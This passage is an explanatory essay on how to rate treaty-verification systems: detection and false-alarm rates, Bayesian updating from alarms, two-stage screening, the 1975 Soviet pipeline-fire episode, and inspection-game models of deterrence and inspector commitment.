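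The parties could also buy both systems. O'Neill pointed out that a system that collects extra information on top of the original is always better, and a user can at worst ignore the addition. If the errors of A and B are independent, sounding an alarm only when both systems do gives a detection probability of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The resulting likelihood ratio is 95, far higher than that of either system alone.

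The combined result depends heavily on whether the two systems' errors are independent. In the worst case, every innocent event that sets off a false alarm in B also sets one off in A, and A catches every violation that B misses. The same rule then gives 75% detection and 2% false alarms, which is worse than using B alone. De Oliveira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a choice between two actions, such as accusing or not, a user who knows nothing about how the sources' errors are related cannot guarantee a better result than the best single source provides. A claim that two systems together are very reliable therefore needs evidence about how their errors are related.

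When two curves cross, the usual single-number summary of the graph, the area under the curve, can also mislead. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect system. It is 0.775 for System A and 0.89 for System B, so B ranks higher even though A is better for some users. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) accepts a larger area as the sign of a better test only if the curves do not cross. As *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) explains, the area averages detection probabilities with equal weight on every false-alarm rate. A rate of 80% counts as much as a rate of 1%, though few treaties would last long with so many false alarms. Hardt and Recht plot two curves with the same area. If the user caps the false-alarm rate at 10%, one system detects up to 80% of positive cases and the other only 50%.

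### Size, concealment and time

Smaller and better hidden violations have lower curves, and so do those that the monitors have less time to find.

The table below shows this for the heat sensor. It assumes that the extra heat is proportional to the factory's output, that insulation hides half of it, and that measurement errors are independent from day to day. The threshold varies to keep the false-alarm rate at 16% per day in the first column and 16% per week in the second.

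| Violation | Detection from one day's reading | Detection from a seven-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Full production, no insulation | 79% | Over 99% |
| Full production with insulation | 46% | 92% |
| Quarter production, no insulation | 29% | 58% |
| Quarter production with insulation | 22% | 34% |

The seller of this sensor could truthfully advertise a detection probability of 99%, while a critic could truthfully cite 22%. Averaging over a week partly cancels random errors, so the threshold can be lowered to about 44 without causing more false alarms. A cold spell lasting all week would undo some of that gain. Averaging also delays the answer by a week, during which the factory makes more components.

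Real monitoring depends on the same three things. According to the National Academies, the international seismic network for the test ban has a 90% chance of detecting explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, if the bomb is in close contact with the surrounding rock. A tester can muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, but in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America the explosion would still have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10% or less. Detection here means registering the signal, which comes before deciding whether it was an earthquake. A 90% detection probability is therefore meaningful only if the report also gives the size of the explosion and how the tester set it off.

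Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, gives a much fuller rating than most. The 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for checking compliance. Huber designed a fleet of inspector satellites that would fire a weak beam at other satellites and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off in response. In the test case, 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 Starlink internet satellites within five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per inspection. The whole campaign would produce about eight false alarms, and a second, more thorough inspection would resolve each one.

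The 90% depends on how long inspections have run and how many warheads are hidden. In Huber's simulation, the fleet reaches a tenth of the satellites by day 115 and half by day 673. If the warhead is equally likely to be in any satellite, the chance of having found it is about 9% after four months and 45% after 22 months. A cheaper plan would inspect only a random tenth of the satellites over the five years. It would have a 9% chance of finding a single hidden warhead, but a 37% chance of finding at least one if a state had hidden five. By Huber's formula, hiding 20 would raise that chance to about 85%.

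The figures also assume that the satellites' owner keeps them in their orbits while an inspector approaches. Huber notes that a target could trivially evade a long inspection if no treaty required it to stay in its orbit. Arms control treaties are often designed to change such conditions. The Congressional Research Service describes treaty provisions that aim to make cheating more complicated and expensive, or its detection more timely. If these provisions work, the same sensors have a higher detection probability, but only while the provisions remain in force.

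A usable rating must therefore include the size of the violation, the effort to conceal it and the time allowed for detection. If no time is stated, even a very poor system can be rated as having a high detection probability, since a small chance of detection each month adds up over decades.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

A defender of single ratings could reply that agreeing on a false-alarm rate first would solve the problem. If the 1979 scale had required that no system accuse a complying state in more than 1% of checks, an agency could no longer have improved its grade by lowering its threshold, and a higher detection probability would have meant a better system at that rate.

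It is reasonable to choose a tolerable false-alarm probability and then maximise the probability of detection, as engineers do. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows how to do this. *Detecting a target with quantum entanglement* (2020), a physics paper on radar-like sensing, recommends this method when missed detections and false alarms differ in importance, since missing an enemy aircraft can do far more damage than a false alarm.

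Even when everyone has agreed on a false-alarm rate, a detection probability depends on that rate. Readers therefore need to see both the agreed rate and how many checks are made each year. One false alarm per 1,000 checks means, on average, one every 50 years with 20 inspections a year, but about seven a year with daily readings at 20 factories.

Even when the false-alarm rate is agreed, a detection probability should be reported with the size of the violation, the concealment, the time and sometimes the place. Ericsson (1972), in *The Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Discriminants*, set the false-alarm rate at one earthquake in 1,000 mistaken for an explosion and estimated how often different stations would correctly identify an underground explosion in Nevada. The estimates were 12% for a Canadian network and 78% for a single station at Hagfors in Sweden. Both are cautious lower limits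 at the 99% confidence level, and they were based on different sets of events. At the same false-alarm rate, the estimate for Hagfors was only about 24% for Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan, though this was based on rather few data. Ericsson concluded that such regional differences ruled out simple statements about what seismology could identify worldwide.

Keeping to an agreed false-alarm rate is also difficult, because some innocent events are more likely than others to cause false alarms. The methods Israelsson (1971) tested for telling explosions from earthquakes correctly identified around 90% of the explosions and raised false alarms on a few per cent of the earthquakes. Most of those false alarms came from very deep earthquakes. A network that met its agreed rate in a region of shallow earthquakes could therefore exceed it in a region with many deep ones, even with the same equipment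 and threshold.

A rating at one fixed false-alarm rate is also of little use once a government wants to move its threshold. In a crisis, it may accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a violation. If it chose System B for its higher detection probability at a 2% false-alarm rate, it needs the rest of the curve to see that accepting more false alarms would raise that probability very little.

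Ericsson's own use of a fixed rate avoids some of these problems. The parties choose a point on the graph, such as at least 10% detection with no more than one false alarm in 1,000. A system passes if its curve runs above and to the left of that point. When data are scarce, analysts can test a cautious lower estimate of the curve instead. One Norwegian station passed for explosions in Nevada, with 14% detection, but failed badly for Soviet explosions. A detection probability of 14% would have rated as "low" on the 1979 scale, but Ericsson thought governments could judge it sufficient to deter a violation.

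## How likely is it that an alarm is true, and when should a state accuse?

A government that receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the other side has cheated. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm if a violation has occurred, so it isn't enough to work this out. The government also needs the false-alarm rate and a prior probability, which is the probability it gave to a violation before the alarm.

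### From an alarm to a probability

System A detects 95% of violations and has a 40% false-alarm rate. System B detects 80% and has a 2% false-alarm rate. Suppose inspectors check 2,000 sites and 5% of them, or 100, are in violation. System A will raise an alarm at 95 of the violating sites and 760 of the 1,900 compliant ones, so only 11% of its alarms are true. System B will raise 80 true alarms and 38 false ones, so 68% of its alarms are true.

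Bayes' rule gives the same answers without counting sites. It is simplest in odds, the ratio of the chance of a violation to the chance of compliance. A 5% probability of a violation is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

Odds of violation after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The chance that a site is guilty and sets off an alarm is the prior probability times the detection probability. The chance that it is innocent and sets off an alarm is one minus the prior probability, times the false-alarm rate. An alarm leaves only these two possibilities, so their ratio gives the new odds of guilt, which equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For System A, prior odds of 1 to 19 times a likelihood ratio of 2.375 give new odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. For System B, the same prior odds times a likelihood ratio of 40 give new odds of 40 to 19, or a probability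 of 68%.

The rule works for silence too. If no alarm sounds, the 5% falls to 0.4% under System A and to 1.1% under System B.

If the prior probability of a violation is 30%, an alarm from A is true 50% of the time and one from B 94% of the time. A manufacturer can't state what share of a sensor's alarms will be true, because that depends on where and when someone uses the sensor.

### Two governments, one alarm

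Suppose two governments share the data from System B. One trusts the inspected state and puts the prior probability of a violation at 1%. The other distrusts it and puts the prior at 30%. After the same alarm, the trusting government should raise its estimate to 29% and the distrustful one to 94%.

O'Neill argued that both can be rational. A prior probability can come from real experience of the other side's goals and political culture rather than from prejudice or stubbornness. The two governments also agree on how strong the alarm is as evidence, since each has multiplied its odds by 40. A second alarm with independent errors would bring them close to agreement, at 94% and over 99%. Alarms from System A would do much less, as the first would leave them at 2% and 50%.

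Some disagreements are still unjustified. A government that is suspicious because of an earlier alarm must not count that alarm again as new evidence. It should also become less suspicious after checks that raise no alarm. If the checks' errors are independent, three such checks by System B should lower even the distrustful government's estimated probability of a violation from 30% to below 1%, unless it suspects a kind of violation that B cannot detect. The prior may also fall when monitoring improves, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

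### What each mistake costs

A probability alone doesn't tell a government what to do. O'Neill gives the standard rule from decision theory, which uses the government's values for four outcomes:

- V1: it accuses a state that has violated.
- V2: it accuses a state that has complied.
- V3: it does not accuse a state that has violated.
- V4: it does not accuse a state that has complied.

If P is the probability of a violation after the evidence, the government should accuse when

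P × V1 + (1 − P) × V2 > P × V3 + (1 − P) × V4

The loss from a miss is V1 − V3, how much better off the government would have been if it had accused the violator. The loss from a false accusation is V4 − V2. Rearranging the inequality shows that the government should accuse when P exceeds the loss from a false accusation divided by the sum of the two losses. If the loss from a miss is four times the loss from a false accusation, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

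The harm from a miss is less than the full damage from the violation, because an accusation might not have undone that damage. A government that would do nothing after a correct accusation gains little by making one, so it needs to be nearly certain before it risks a false one.

With a prior of 5% and a cut-off of 20%, an alarm from System B justifies an accusation, but one from System A does not. If each false accusation counts as one unit of harm and each miss as four, a government that never accuses anyone suffers 20 units on average over 100 checks. One that accuses on every alarm from B suffers about 6, and one that accuses on every alarm from A suffers 39. Acting on A's alarms would therefore be almost twice as harmful as having no monitoring, even though A would rate as "high confidence" on the 1979 scale.

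At a prior of 30%, an alarm from A justifies an accusation. But 30% is above the cut-off, so under the rule the government should accuse even before any monitoring, and monitoring is useful mainly because the absence of an alarm can clear the suspect. Few governments would behave this way. The rule gives this odd result because it allows only two options, while a real government can also ask a confidential question. If failing to ask about a real violation is nine times as bad as asking needlessly, the government should ask once the probability passes 10%. At a prior of 5%, an alarm from A justifies a question but not an accusation.

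O'Neill distinguishes ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what to believe, from ambivalence, which is uncertainty about what to do. Ambiguity is greatest when a violation is 50% likely. But if a government's cut-off for making an accusation is 20%, its decision is easy at 50% and hard near 20%. In the 1980s, American officials asked for verification that left little ambiguity, but this would not necessarily have made their decisions easier.

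### Systems that cry wolf

In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) explains why operators often dislike alarm systems that do well in tests. Developers usually look at the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, while operators care more about how many of the alarms they answer are true. Cazares works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, and wrote the paper for officials who manage the purchase of such systems.

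Cazares describes a hypothetical scanner that examines 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so its detection probability is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Yet only 90 of its 590 alarms, or 15%, are true, because explosives are rare.

Operators may then answer alarms slowly, ignore them or switch them off. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship near Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone on board had turned off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps were a nuisance, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning flashed. In 2006 controllers at Los Angeles International Airport silenced an alert after a false alarm, and two days later two aircraft narrowly missed each other on the ground. Cazares also describes a fatal Amtrak crash near Baltimore in 1987,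 after which investigators found tape wrapped around the warning whistle in the cab. Train crews sometimes muffled these whistles because the sound was annoying, so that case is weaker evidence about false alarms. These three cases don't show how often people disable alarms.

Cargo comes in separate items, so testers can count the harmless ones that raise no alarm. A search for bombs along a road or for hidden sites across a country has no separate items to count. Cazares points out that a false-alarm rate per item has no clear meaning in such searches, and that testers should instead count false alarms per hour, per kilometre or per unit of area. The share of alarms that are true can still be very low. Suppose a satellite search raises 12 false alarms a year, a hidden site exists in one year out of 20, and the search would find it 80% of the time. Only about one alarm in 300 would be true.

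### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Cazares's remedy is to use the scanner only to decide which items need a closer look. A slower and more expensive scanner then examines the 590 suspicious items. In the example, it flags 88 of the 90 explosives among them and 20 of the 500 harmless items, so 81% of the final alarms are true. Together, the two scanners detect 88% of all the explosives, compared with 90% for the first scanner alone.

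Most of the improvement comes from the order of the checks. If the expensive scanner had examined all 10,100 items with the same error rates, only about 20% of its alarms would have been true. The share is much higher for the 590 items because 15% of them contain explosives, compared with 1% of the original cargo. Even a second scanner no better than the first would bring the share of true alarms to 76%, as long as its errors were independent of the first scanner's.

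Systems A and B can work together in the same way. System A checks all 2,000 sites and raises 855 alarms, and inspectors then use System B only at the sites with alarms. If the two systems' errors are independent, B confirms 76 of the 95 true alarms and about 15 of the 760 false ones. The joint detection probability is 76%, the joint false-alarm rate is 0.8%, and a confirmed alarm is true about 83% of the time. A's alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:19 to 1:8, and B's confirmation multiplies those odds by 40, to 5:1.

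Using System B at every site would have caught 80 violations and led to 38 false accusations. If a miss does four times as much harm as a false accusation, that is almost as good as the two-stage check, at 5.9 units of harm per 100 sites compared with 5.6. The stronger argument for screening with A is that inspectors use B 1,145 fewer times, which matters if B means sending a team abroad.

These figures assume that an innocent site that sets off a false alarm in A is no more likely than any other innocent site to set one off in B. Suppose instead that both systems measure heat, so an innocent furnace can set off either one. If B wrongly confirms 3.5% of A's false alarms instead of 2%, a confirmed alarm is true 74% of the time. At 5%, all of B's false alarms fall on sites where A has already raised one, and the figure drops to 67%, no better than an alarm from B alone. Cazares's cargo example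 has the same weakness, since it assumes that the expensive scanner flags only 4% of the harmless items that the cheap one wrongly flagged. If it flagged 40% of them, only 31% of the final alarms would be true.

A good follow-up check therefore uses a different kind of evidence. In O'Neill's example, drilling for radioactivity after a seismic alarm works because an earthquake may look like an explosion on a seismometer but leaves no fission products in the rock. Having a second analyst read the same seismogram would be cheaper, but that analyst could easily make the same mistake, especially after hearing the first one's opinion.

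### The Soviet gas fires

On 18 October 1975, an American early-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean detected an infrared flash from the Soviet Union, and its sensors blacked out. The flash was 1,000 times brighter than a long-range missile launch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*. According to a report from the time, quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2004), there were five more such incidents, and the radiation lasted over four hours at least once. Some American intelligence and technical experts suspected that the Soviets had blinded the satellite with a laser, which could have violated the promise in the 1972 SALT agreements not to interfere with the other side's national technical means.

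After further analysis, the United States concluded that there had been no questionable Soviet activity. The light had come from several large fires at broken natural gas pipelines. The State Department gave this account in a July 1979 report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), and added that the events had not affected American monitoring capabilities. By then officials had also given the explanation to the press, which had carried several reports of Soviet violations.

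Bayes' rule shows how a new innocent explanation can change the conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts thought a laser test had a one in ten chance of producing such a signal and innocent causes had a one in 1,000 chance. The likelihood ratio would be 100, and a 5% prior probability of a test would rise to 84%. If they then learned that pipeline fires raised the chance of an innocent signal to one in 20, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to under 10%. The probability would have dropped from well above a 20% cut-off to well below it with no change in the satellite's data.

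O'Neill found that many technical studies of verification calculated only how likely a complying state would be to produce the evidence, and inferred guilt when that probability was low. This inference works only if a violator would have been reasonably likely to produce the same evidence. For example, a four-hour glare much brighter than a missile launch is surprising if nobody is firing a laser, but it is not obvious that a laser test would look like that either.

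The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reported that military analysts found the pipeline explanation "less than convincing". The energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire, and infrared images from military weather satellites showed no natural source strong enough. The images are the better objection because they tested the fire explanation directly, but a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place only a few times a day and could have missed a fire. A burst gas pipeline is also not a typical natural fire. The Heritage Foundation added that the sources were not at known Soviet test facilities, which if anything makes a laser less likely.

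According to The Christian Science Monitor, the pipeline explanation was widely accepted by 1984. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*, a history of the satellites, says only that the Pentagon dropped its laser claim after deciding that gas fires were a possible cause. Accounts also differ on whether Washington asked Moscow about the incidents. *Getting Ready for SALT*, a speech from the time of the SALT II debate, says that it did, but the State Department did not list them among the questions it had raised with the Soviets.

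The follow-up removed the grounds for an accusation, but the Air Force still modified some of its sensors to make them harder to blind with a laser. This was consistent with the cost rule, because protecting a satellite does not harm a complying partner. It can therefore be worthwhile even when the probability that an alarm is true is far too low to justify an accusation.

### Can anyone state an honest prior?

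These calculations need a prior probability, and a critic could reasonably say that nobody has one. Cazares suggests estimating how common threats are from past records or intelligence tips. A cargo screener may have such records, but a government considering a new treaty has few earlier cases to count, and successful cheating may never have been recorded. A figure such as 5% may mostly reflect an official's general view of the other country.

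The critic is right that no single prior deserves much trust. Analysts can instead report the result for a range of priors and let each reader find the row that matches their own view:

| Prior probability of violation | After an alarm from A | After an alarm from B | After alarms from both, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 29% | 49% |
| 5% | 11% | 68% | 83% |
| 20% | 37% | 91% | 96% |
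| 50% | 70% | 98% | 99% |

This requires no new tests. Cazares points out that testers can use equal numbers of threats and harmless items, measure the two error rates, and then calculate the share of alarms that are true for any realistic prior.

With a cut-off of 20%, an alarm from B justifies an accusation in every row, so governments that disagree about the prior can still agree to accuse. An alarm from A has between a 2% and 70% chance of being true, depending on the prior, so those governments could disagree about whether to accuse.

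Analysts can also calculate the lowest prior at which an alarm would justify an accusation, which is 9.5% for System A and 0.6% for System B with the same cut-off. An official who can't choose between priors of 3% and 8% doesn't need to, because at either one an alarm from System B would justify an accusation and an alarm from System A would not. The harm from each type of error is as uncertain as the prior, and analysts can vary it in the same way. If a miss does only as much harm as a false accusation, the lowest priors rise to about 30% for System A and 2.4% for System B.

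An official who wants an accusation could drop the low priors from the range after seeing the alarm, so governments should agree on the range before monitoring starts. Refusing to state a prior is no safer, because a decision to accuse still assumes one. If a government considers missing a violation four times as bad as making a false accusation, and it accuses on every alarm from System A, it is acting as if the chance of a violation before the alarm was at least 9.5%.

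## How do false alarms affect deterrence?

The calculations so far took the prior probability of a violation as given, but it depends partly on the monitoring. A government thinking of cheating will consider how likely the other side is to catch it, and how likely the other side is to accuse it even if it complies. More frequent false alarms reduce the benefit of complying.

### What is compliance worth?

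Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modelled this choice at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. One state, the inspectee, either complies with a limit on the size of its nuclear tests or violates it. The other state, the inspector, measures each test. A measurement above a threshold is an alarm, and the inspector challenges the inspectee after every alarm.

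The table lists the four possible outcomes from best to worst for the inspectee. The order is Weissenberger's, and the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Value to the inspectee |
|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | 1 |
| Accepted compliance | 0.8 |
| Challenged cheating | 0.2 |
| Challenged compliance | 0 |

The worst outcome for a state is to be falsely accused while complying, because a state that cheats keeps some benefit from its violation even after it is challenged.

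Let D be the detection probability and F the false-alarm rate. On average, the two choices are worth:

Complying = 0.8 × (1 − F) + 0 × F = 0.8 − 0.8F

Cheating = 0.2 × D + 1 × (1 − D) = 1 − 0.8D

The inspectee complies if 0.8 − 0.8F is greater than 1 − 0.8D, which means the detection probability D must exceed the false-alarm rate F by more than 25 percentage points.

A system with 90% detection and 70% false alarms would rate as "high confidence" on the 1979 scale, but it fails this test because complying is worth 0.24 and cheating is worth 0.28. A system with 50% detection and 5% false alarms passes easily, with complying worth 0.76 and cheating worth 0.60.

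For any set of values, the condition is:

D × loss from being caught > gain from undetected cheating + F × loss from a false challenge

Here, undetected cheating gains a party 0.2 over accepted compliance. Being caught loses a cheater 0.8, the difference between undetected and challenged cheating. A false challenge also loses a compliant party 0.8, the difference between accepted and challenged compliance. A rating that gives only the detection probability, D, leaves out the loss from false challenges.

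### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a treaty allows one reading of the heat sensor outside the factory, and the factory's owner has the values in the table. A threshold of 30 would detect 99.7% of violations but would not deter the owner, because 84% of readings from a compliant factory would also lead to a challenge. Any whole-number threshold from 34 to 64 would deter the owner.

Weissenberger's inspector would choose a threshold of 64. Once the inspectee is deterred, the inspector's only remaining concern is minimizing false challenges, so it should use the highest threshold that still deters. At 64, the sensor detects only 27% of violations, which rates "low" on the 1979 scale, and raises false alarms on 0.8% of innocent readings.

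This choice leaves no room for error. At a threshold of 65, the inspectee switches from complying to cheating, so the inspector's payoff falls abruptly. Weissenberger therefore thought it natural to set the threshold some distance below that. A threshold of 57 would raise the false-alarm rate to 4.5%, but it would still deter an inspectee that valued accepted compliance at only 0.6.

Repeated checks can also undo deterrence. Suppose that the system with 50% detection and 5% false alarms checks a site every week, that its errors are independent, and that a single alarm leads to a challenge. Over a year it would catch almost every continuing violation, but it would also trigger challenges to 93% of complying states. The gap between the two rates would be only 7 percentage points, so a system that deters violations with one check a year would fail to deter them with 52.

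The remedy is to require more evidence before challenging a state. If the inspector waited for ten alarms within the year, it would still catch practically every year-long violation and would falsely challenge fewer than one complying state in 1,000. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) analysed a general version of this problem in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. They showed that if neither side's gains and losses depend on when an alarm comes, only the overall detection and false-alarm probabilities matter, so the inspector need not raise an alarm before the last check. When early warning is valuable, waiting for ten alarms has a drawback, because a factory that cheats from January would typically not set off the tenth until about May.

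### Violators, compliers and deterrables

An inspector rarely knows how much the other side wants to cheat. Weissenberger therefore assigned probabilities to three types of inspectee. A complier keeps the agreement regardless of the monitoring. A violator breaks it regardless, either because it would rather cheat and be challenged than comply and have its compliance accepted, or because the available monitoring system is too weak to deter it. A deterrable inspectee prefers to cheat but will comply if the monitoring is good enough.

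If the inspectee is probably deterrable, the inspector should use the threshold just described. If it is probably a complier, the false alarms may do more harm than the deterrence is worth. When violators can be ruled out, checking is better than accepting everything if:

Probability of a deterrable × harm from an undetected violation > F × harm from a false challenge

For example, suppose that deterrence requires accepting a 20% false-alarm rate and that a false challenge does half as much harm as an undetected violation. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the inspectee can be deterred exceeds 10%.

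Below that level, the inspector can often do better by raising the threshold beyond the point of deterrence than by stopping its checks. A deterrable state then cheats but is sometimes caught, and compliant states face fewer false challenges. Weissenberger found that having no verification is strictly the best choice only if challenging a violation would do nothing to reduce the damage.

If the only possible types are compliers and violators, the threshold cannot influence anyone's behaviour. The inspector then weighs the probability of a violation against the harm from each of the two errors, as in the decision whether to accuse. The more likely a violator is, the lower the threshold should be. At the extreme, the inspector challenges everything, which Weissenberger considered equivalent to having no treaty.

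As relations with Moscow improved around 1990, some American experts who had insisted on strict verification began to say that it mattered less. Kenneth Adelman, who had headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published an article in 1990 calling verification more difficult and less important. Weissenberger's model helped to explain this shift. The Soviet Union had become more likely to be a complier, so the same reasoning that once justified strict checks now justified looser ones.

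### A better test with weaker evidence of guilt

Weissenberger's inspector follows its rule automatically. O'Neill let the inspector choose whether to accuse after each reading, and assumed that the inspectee would anticipate this choice. The inspectee's willingness to cheat then depends on how readily the inspector accuses, and the inspector's willingness to accuse depends on how likely cheating is. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side could do better by changing its own, even if it knew the other's.

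In O'Neill's first example, the inspector's payoff is 1 if the inspectee complies and is not accused, 0 if the inspector makes an accusation, and −1 if a violation goes unchallenged. The inspector should therefore accuse when the probability of guilt exceeds 50%. The inspectee gets 0 for complying, whether or not it is accused, and −1 for cheating and being accused. Only the inspectee knows its payoff from undetected cheating. The inspector considers any value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

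The inspector has an indicator that signals either guilt or innocence, and the example compares an original version with an improved one.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 30% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of an accusation after an alarm | 100% | 62% |
| Chance of an accusation without an alarm | 3% | 0% |
| Probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
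| Probability of guilt after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt without an alarm | 50% | 3% |
| Inspector's average payoff (recomputed) | 0.00 | 0.77 |

With the improved indicator, 76% of violators set off an alarm and the inspector accuses 62% of those, or 47% of all violators. An inspectee then cheats only if it values undetected cheating at more than 0.88, which is true 12% of the time. An alarm is 7.6 times as likely from a violator as from a complier, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of a violation from 12% to 50%. At 50%, the inspector does equally well by accusing or staying silent, so it is willing to accuse after 62% of alarms, as the calculation assumed.

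An alarm from the original indicator is much weaker evidence of cheating than one from the improved indicator, because a violator is only 1.5 times as likely as a compliant party to trigger it. But cheating is so common under the original indicator that an inspector who sees an alarm can still be 63% sure of guilt. The inspector is less sure after an alarm from the improved indicator because it has deterred most of the cheating.

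The improved indicator also makes it harder to decide whether to accuse after an alarm. With the original indicator, accusing is worth 0 and staying silent is worth −0.26, so the inspector should clearly accuse. With the improved one, both are worth 0. Officials who judged the indicators by how much doubt remained after an alarm would have chosen the original, which is worse.

O'Neill printed the inspector's payoffs as 0.727 with the original indicator and 0.891 with the improved one, but these figures add the loss from missed violations instead of subtracting it. With the original indicator, undisturbed compliance contributes 0.364 and missed violations subtract 0.364, leaving 0. With the improved indicator, the figures are 0.829 and 0.062, leaving 0.77. The correction strengthens the argument for the improved indicator, because the original is worth no more to the inspector than accusing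 every time without looking, which also gives a payoff of 0.

False alarms weaken deterrence by making the inspector less willing to act on an alarm. If the improved indicator kept its 76% detection probability but had a 30% false-alarm rate, the inspector would accuse after only 55% of alarms, and the probability of cheating would rise from 12% to 28%. The inspectee loses nothing from a false accusation in this example, so false accusations cannot make compliance less attractive.

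### When better monitoring increases cheating

In O'Neill's second example, one indicator has a 44% detection probability and a 20% false-alarm rate, while another has a 46% detection probability and a 10% false-alarm rate. The second indicator is better on both measures, but switching to it raises the probability of cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%.

This happens because the inspector becomes more cautious about making accusations. With the first indicator, it accuses some inspectees that set off no alarm, because the absence of an alarm from such a poor indicator is only weak evidence of compliance. With the second, it almost never accuses an inspectee without an alarm. Its chance of accusing a complier falls from 24% to 10%, but its chance of accusing a violator also falls slightly, from 46.7% to 46.2%. The inspectee anticipates this and becomes a little more willing to cheat.

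O'Neill concluded that both sides would prefer the better indicator anyway, but that doesn't seem to hold for the inspector in this example. The paper does not list the values used, but its probabilities fit the first example's values if undisturbed compliance is worth 0.1 to the inspector instead of 1. The inspector's payoff is then 0 with either indicator. The printed payoffs, 0.133 and 0.154, contain the same sign error as before. The example does show that a better test can lead to more cheating, although the effect is small and both indicators are too poor to be worth anything to the inspector.

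The model also helps interpret a real alarm from 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash that looked like a nuclear explosion over the ocean near southern Africa. Some people doubted that it was a test because the sea there was so rough, but a state that wanted to hide a test might choose a place where nobody would expect one. O'Neill showed that, within the model, anything that makes cheating harder makes it less likely, and that the inspector should then demand more evidence before accusing. The rough sea therefore counts in favour of innocence. This assumes that the added difficulty was simply a fact of the situation, so it does not cover a state that chose the site for its rough water.

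### Can an inspector commit itself to a threshold?

In Weissenberger's model, the right threshold makes a deterrable state comply. Any challenge to that state is then a false alarm, so the inspector would be better off accepting everything. But if the state expects the inspector to do that, it will cheat. Weissenberger acknowledged that the solution is therefore not an equilibrium and works only if the inspector can credibly commit to its rule.

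Others had made the same assumption. In a 1988 book on game theory and national security, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour had an inspector with a fixed detector commit to sometimes ignoring the detector and simply announcing a verdict. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce in advance how it would choose when to inspect. The inspectee could not make a similar announcement, because it had already promised to comply and could hardly threaten in public to break that promise.

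O'Neill refused to assume that an inspector would stick to an alarm threshold it had set in advance. Doing so would sometimes mean accusing a state it believes innocent and damaging a treaty it wants to keep. A sensible government would not do that unless something forced it to, and O'Neill thought a modeller should identify what that something is before relying on it.

The disagreement greatly affects the results. In O'Neill's first example, an inspector that could commit to accusing half of all violators would deter all cheating. Commitment would raise its payoff from 0 to 0.57 with the original indicator and from 0.77 to 0.93 with the improved one. But because no one would cheat, every accusation would be false. With the original indicator, the inspector would have to accuse 43% of compliers, which a government seems unlikely to keep doing.

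*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport to illustrate the problem. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect no fines and the city would be tempted to withdraw them, after which passengers would stop paying. In equilibrium, just enough passengers dodge the fare for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

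The same reasoning applies to an arms inspector for whom false alarms are costly. In Avenhaus's model the inspector can check or not check, and regular checks would deter cheating. Without commitment, some cheating remains:

Odds of cheating = (inspector's loss from a false alarm ÷ its gain from catching a violation) ÷ likelihood ratio of an alarm

If catching a violation is worth four times the loss from a false alarm, a state facing System A (95% detection, 40% false alarms) cheats 9.5% of the time. Facing System B (80% detection, 2% false alarms), it cheats 0.6% of the time. Each percentage is also the lowest prior probability of cheating at which an alarm from that system would justify an accusation, because the state cheats just often enough to make alarms worth acting on.

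The penalty for cheating does not appear in the formula. A harsher penalty lets the inspector check less often but does not change the rate of cheating. A lower false-alarm rate does reduce cheating, because it makes each check more worthwhile to the inspector.

Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the inspector always checks and credibly announces its false-alarm rate beforehand. The inspector chooses the lowest rate that deters violation, and the state complies. The survey chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also treats such leadership by the inspector as a natural part of the subject.

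Which assumption is realistic depends on who inspects. An international agency can tell states its procedures in advance, and its own rules make it hard to depart from them. According to Avenhaus and Okada, various international safeguards systems work this way. O'Neill's assumption better fits a rival government, which decides after each alarm how to respond, under the political pressures of the time.

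Treaty negotiators can narrow the gap by attaching a modest response to each alarm. A government may be unable to promise to accuse a partner it believes innocent, but it can more easily agree that every alarm leads to an inspection. A routine inspection also hurts a complying state less than an accusation does, which makes compliance worth more.

### How much depends on the payoffs?

Nobody can measure what a government would gain from secret cheating or lose from a false accusation. The next table changes one value at a time in the first example and gives the detection probability that deterrence would then require.

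| Values for the inspectee | Detection needed with 70% false alarms | Detection needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 95% | 30% |
| Accepted compliance worth 0.6, not 0.8 | Impossible | 54% |
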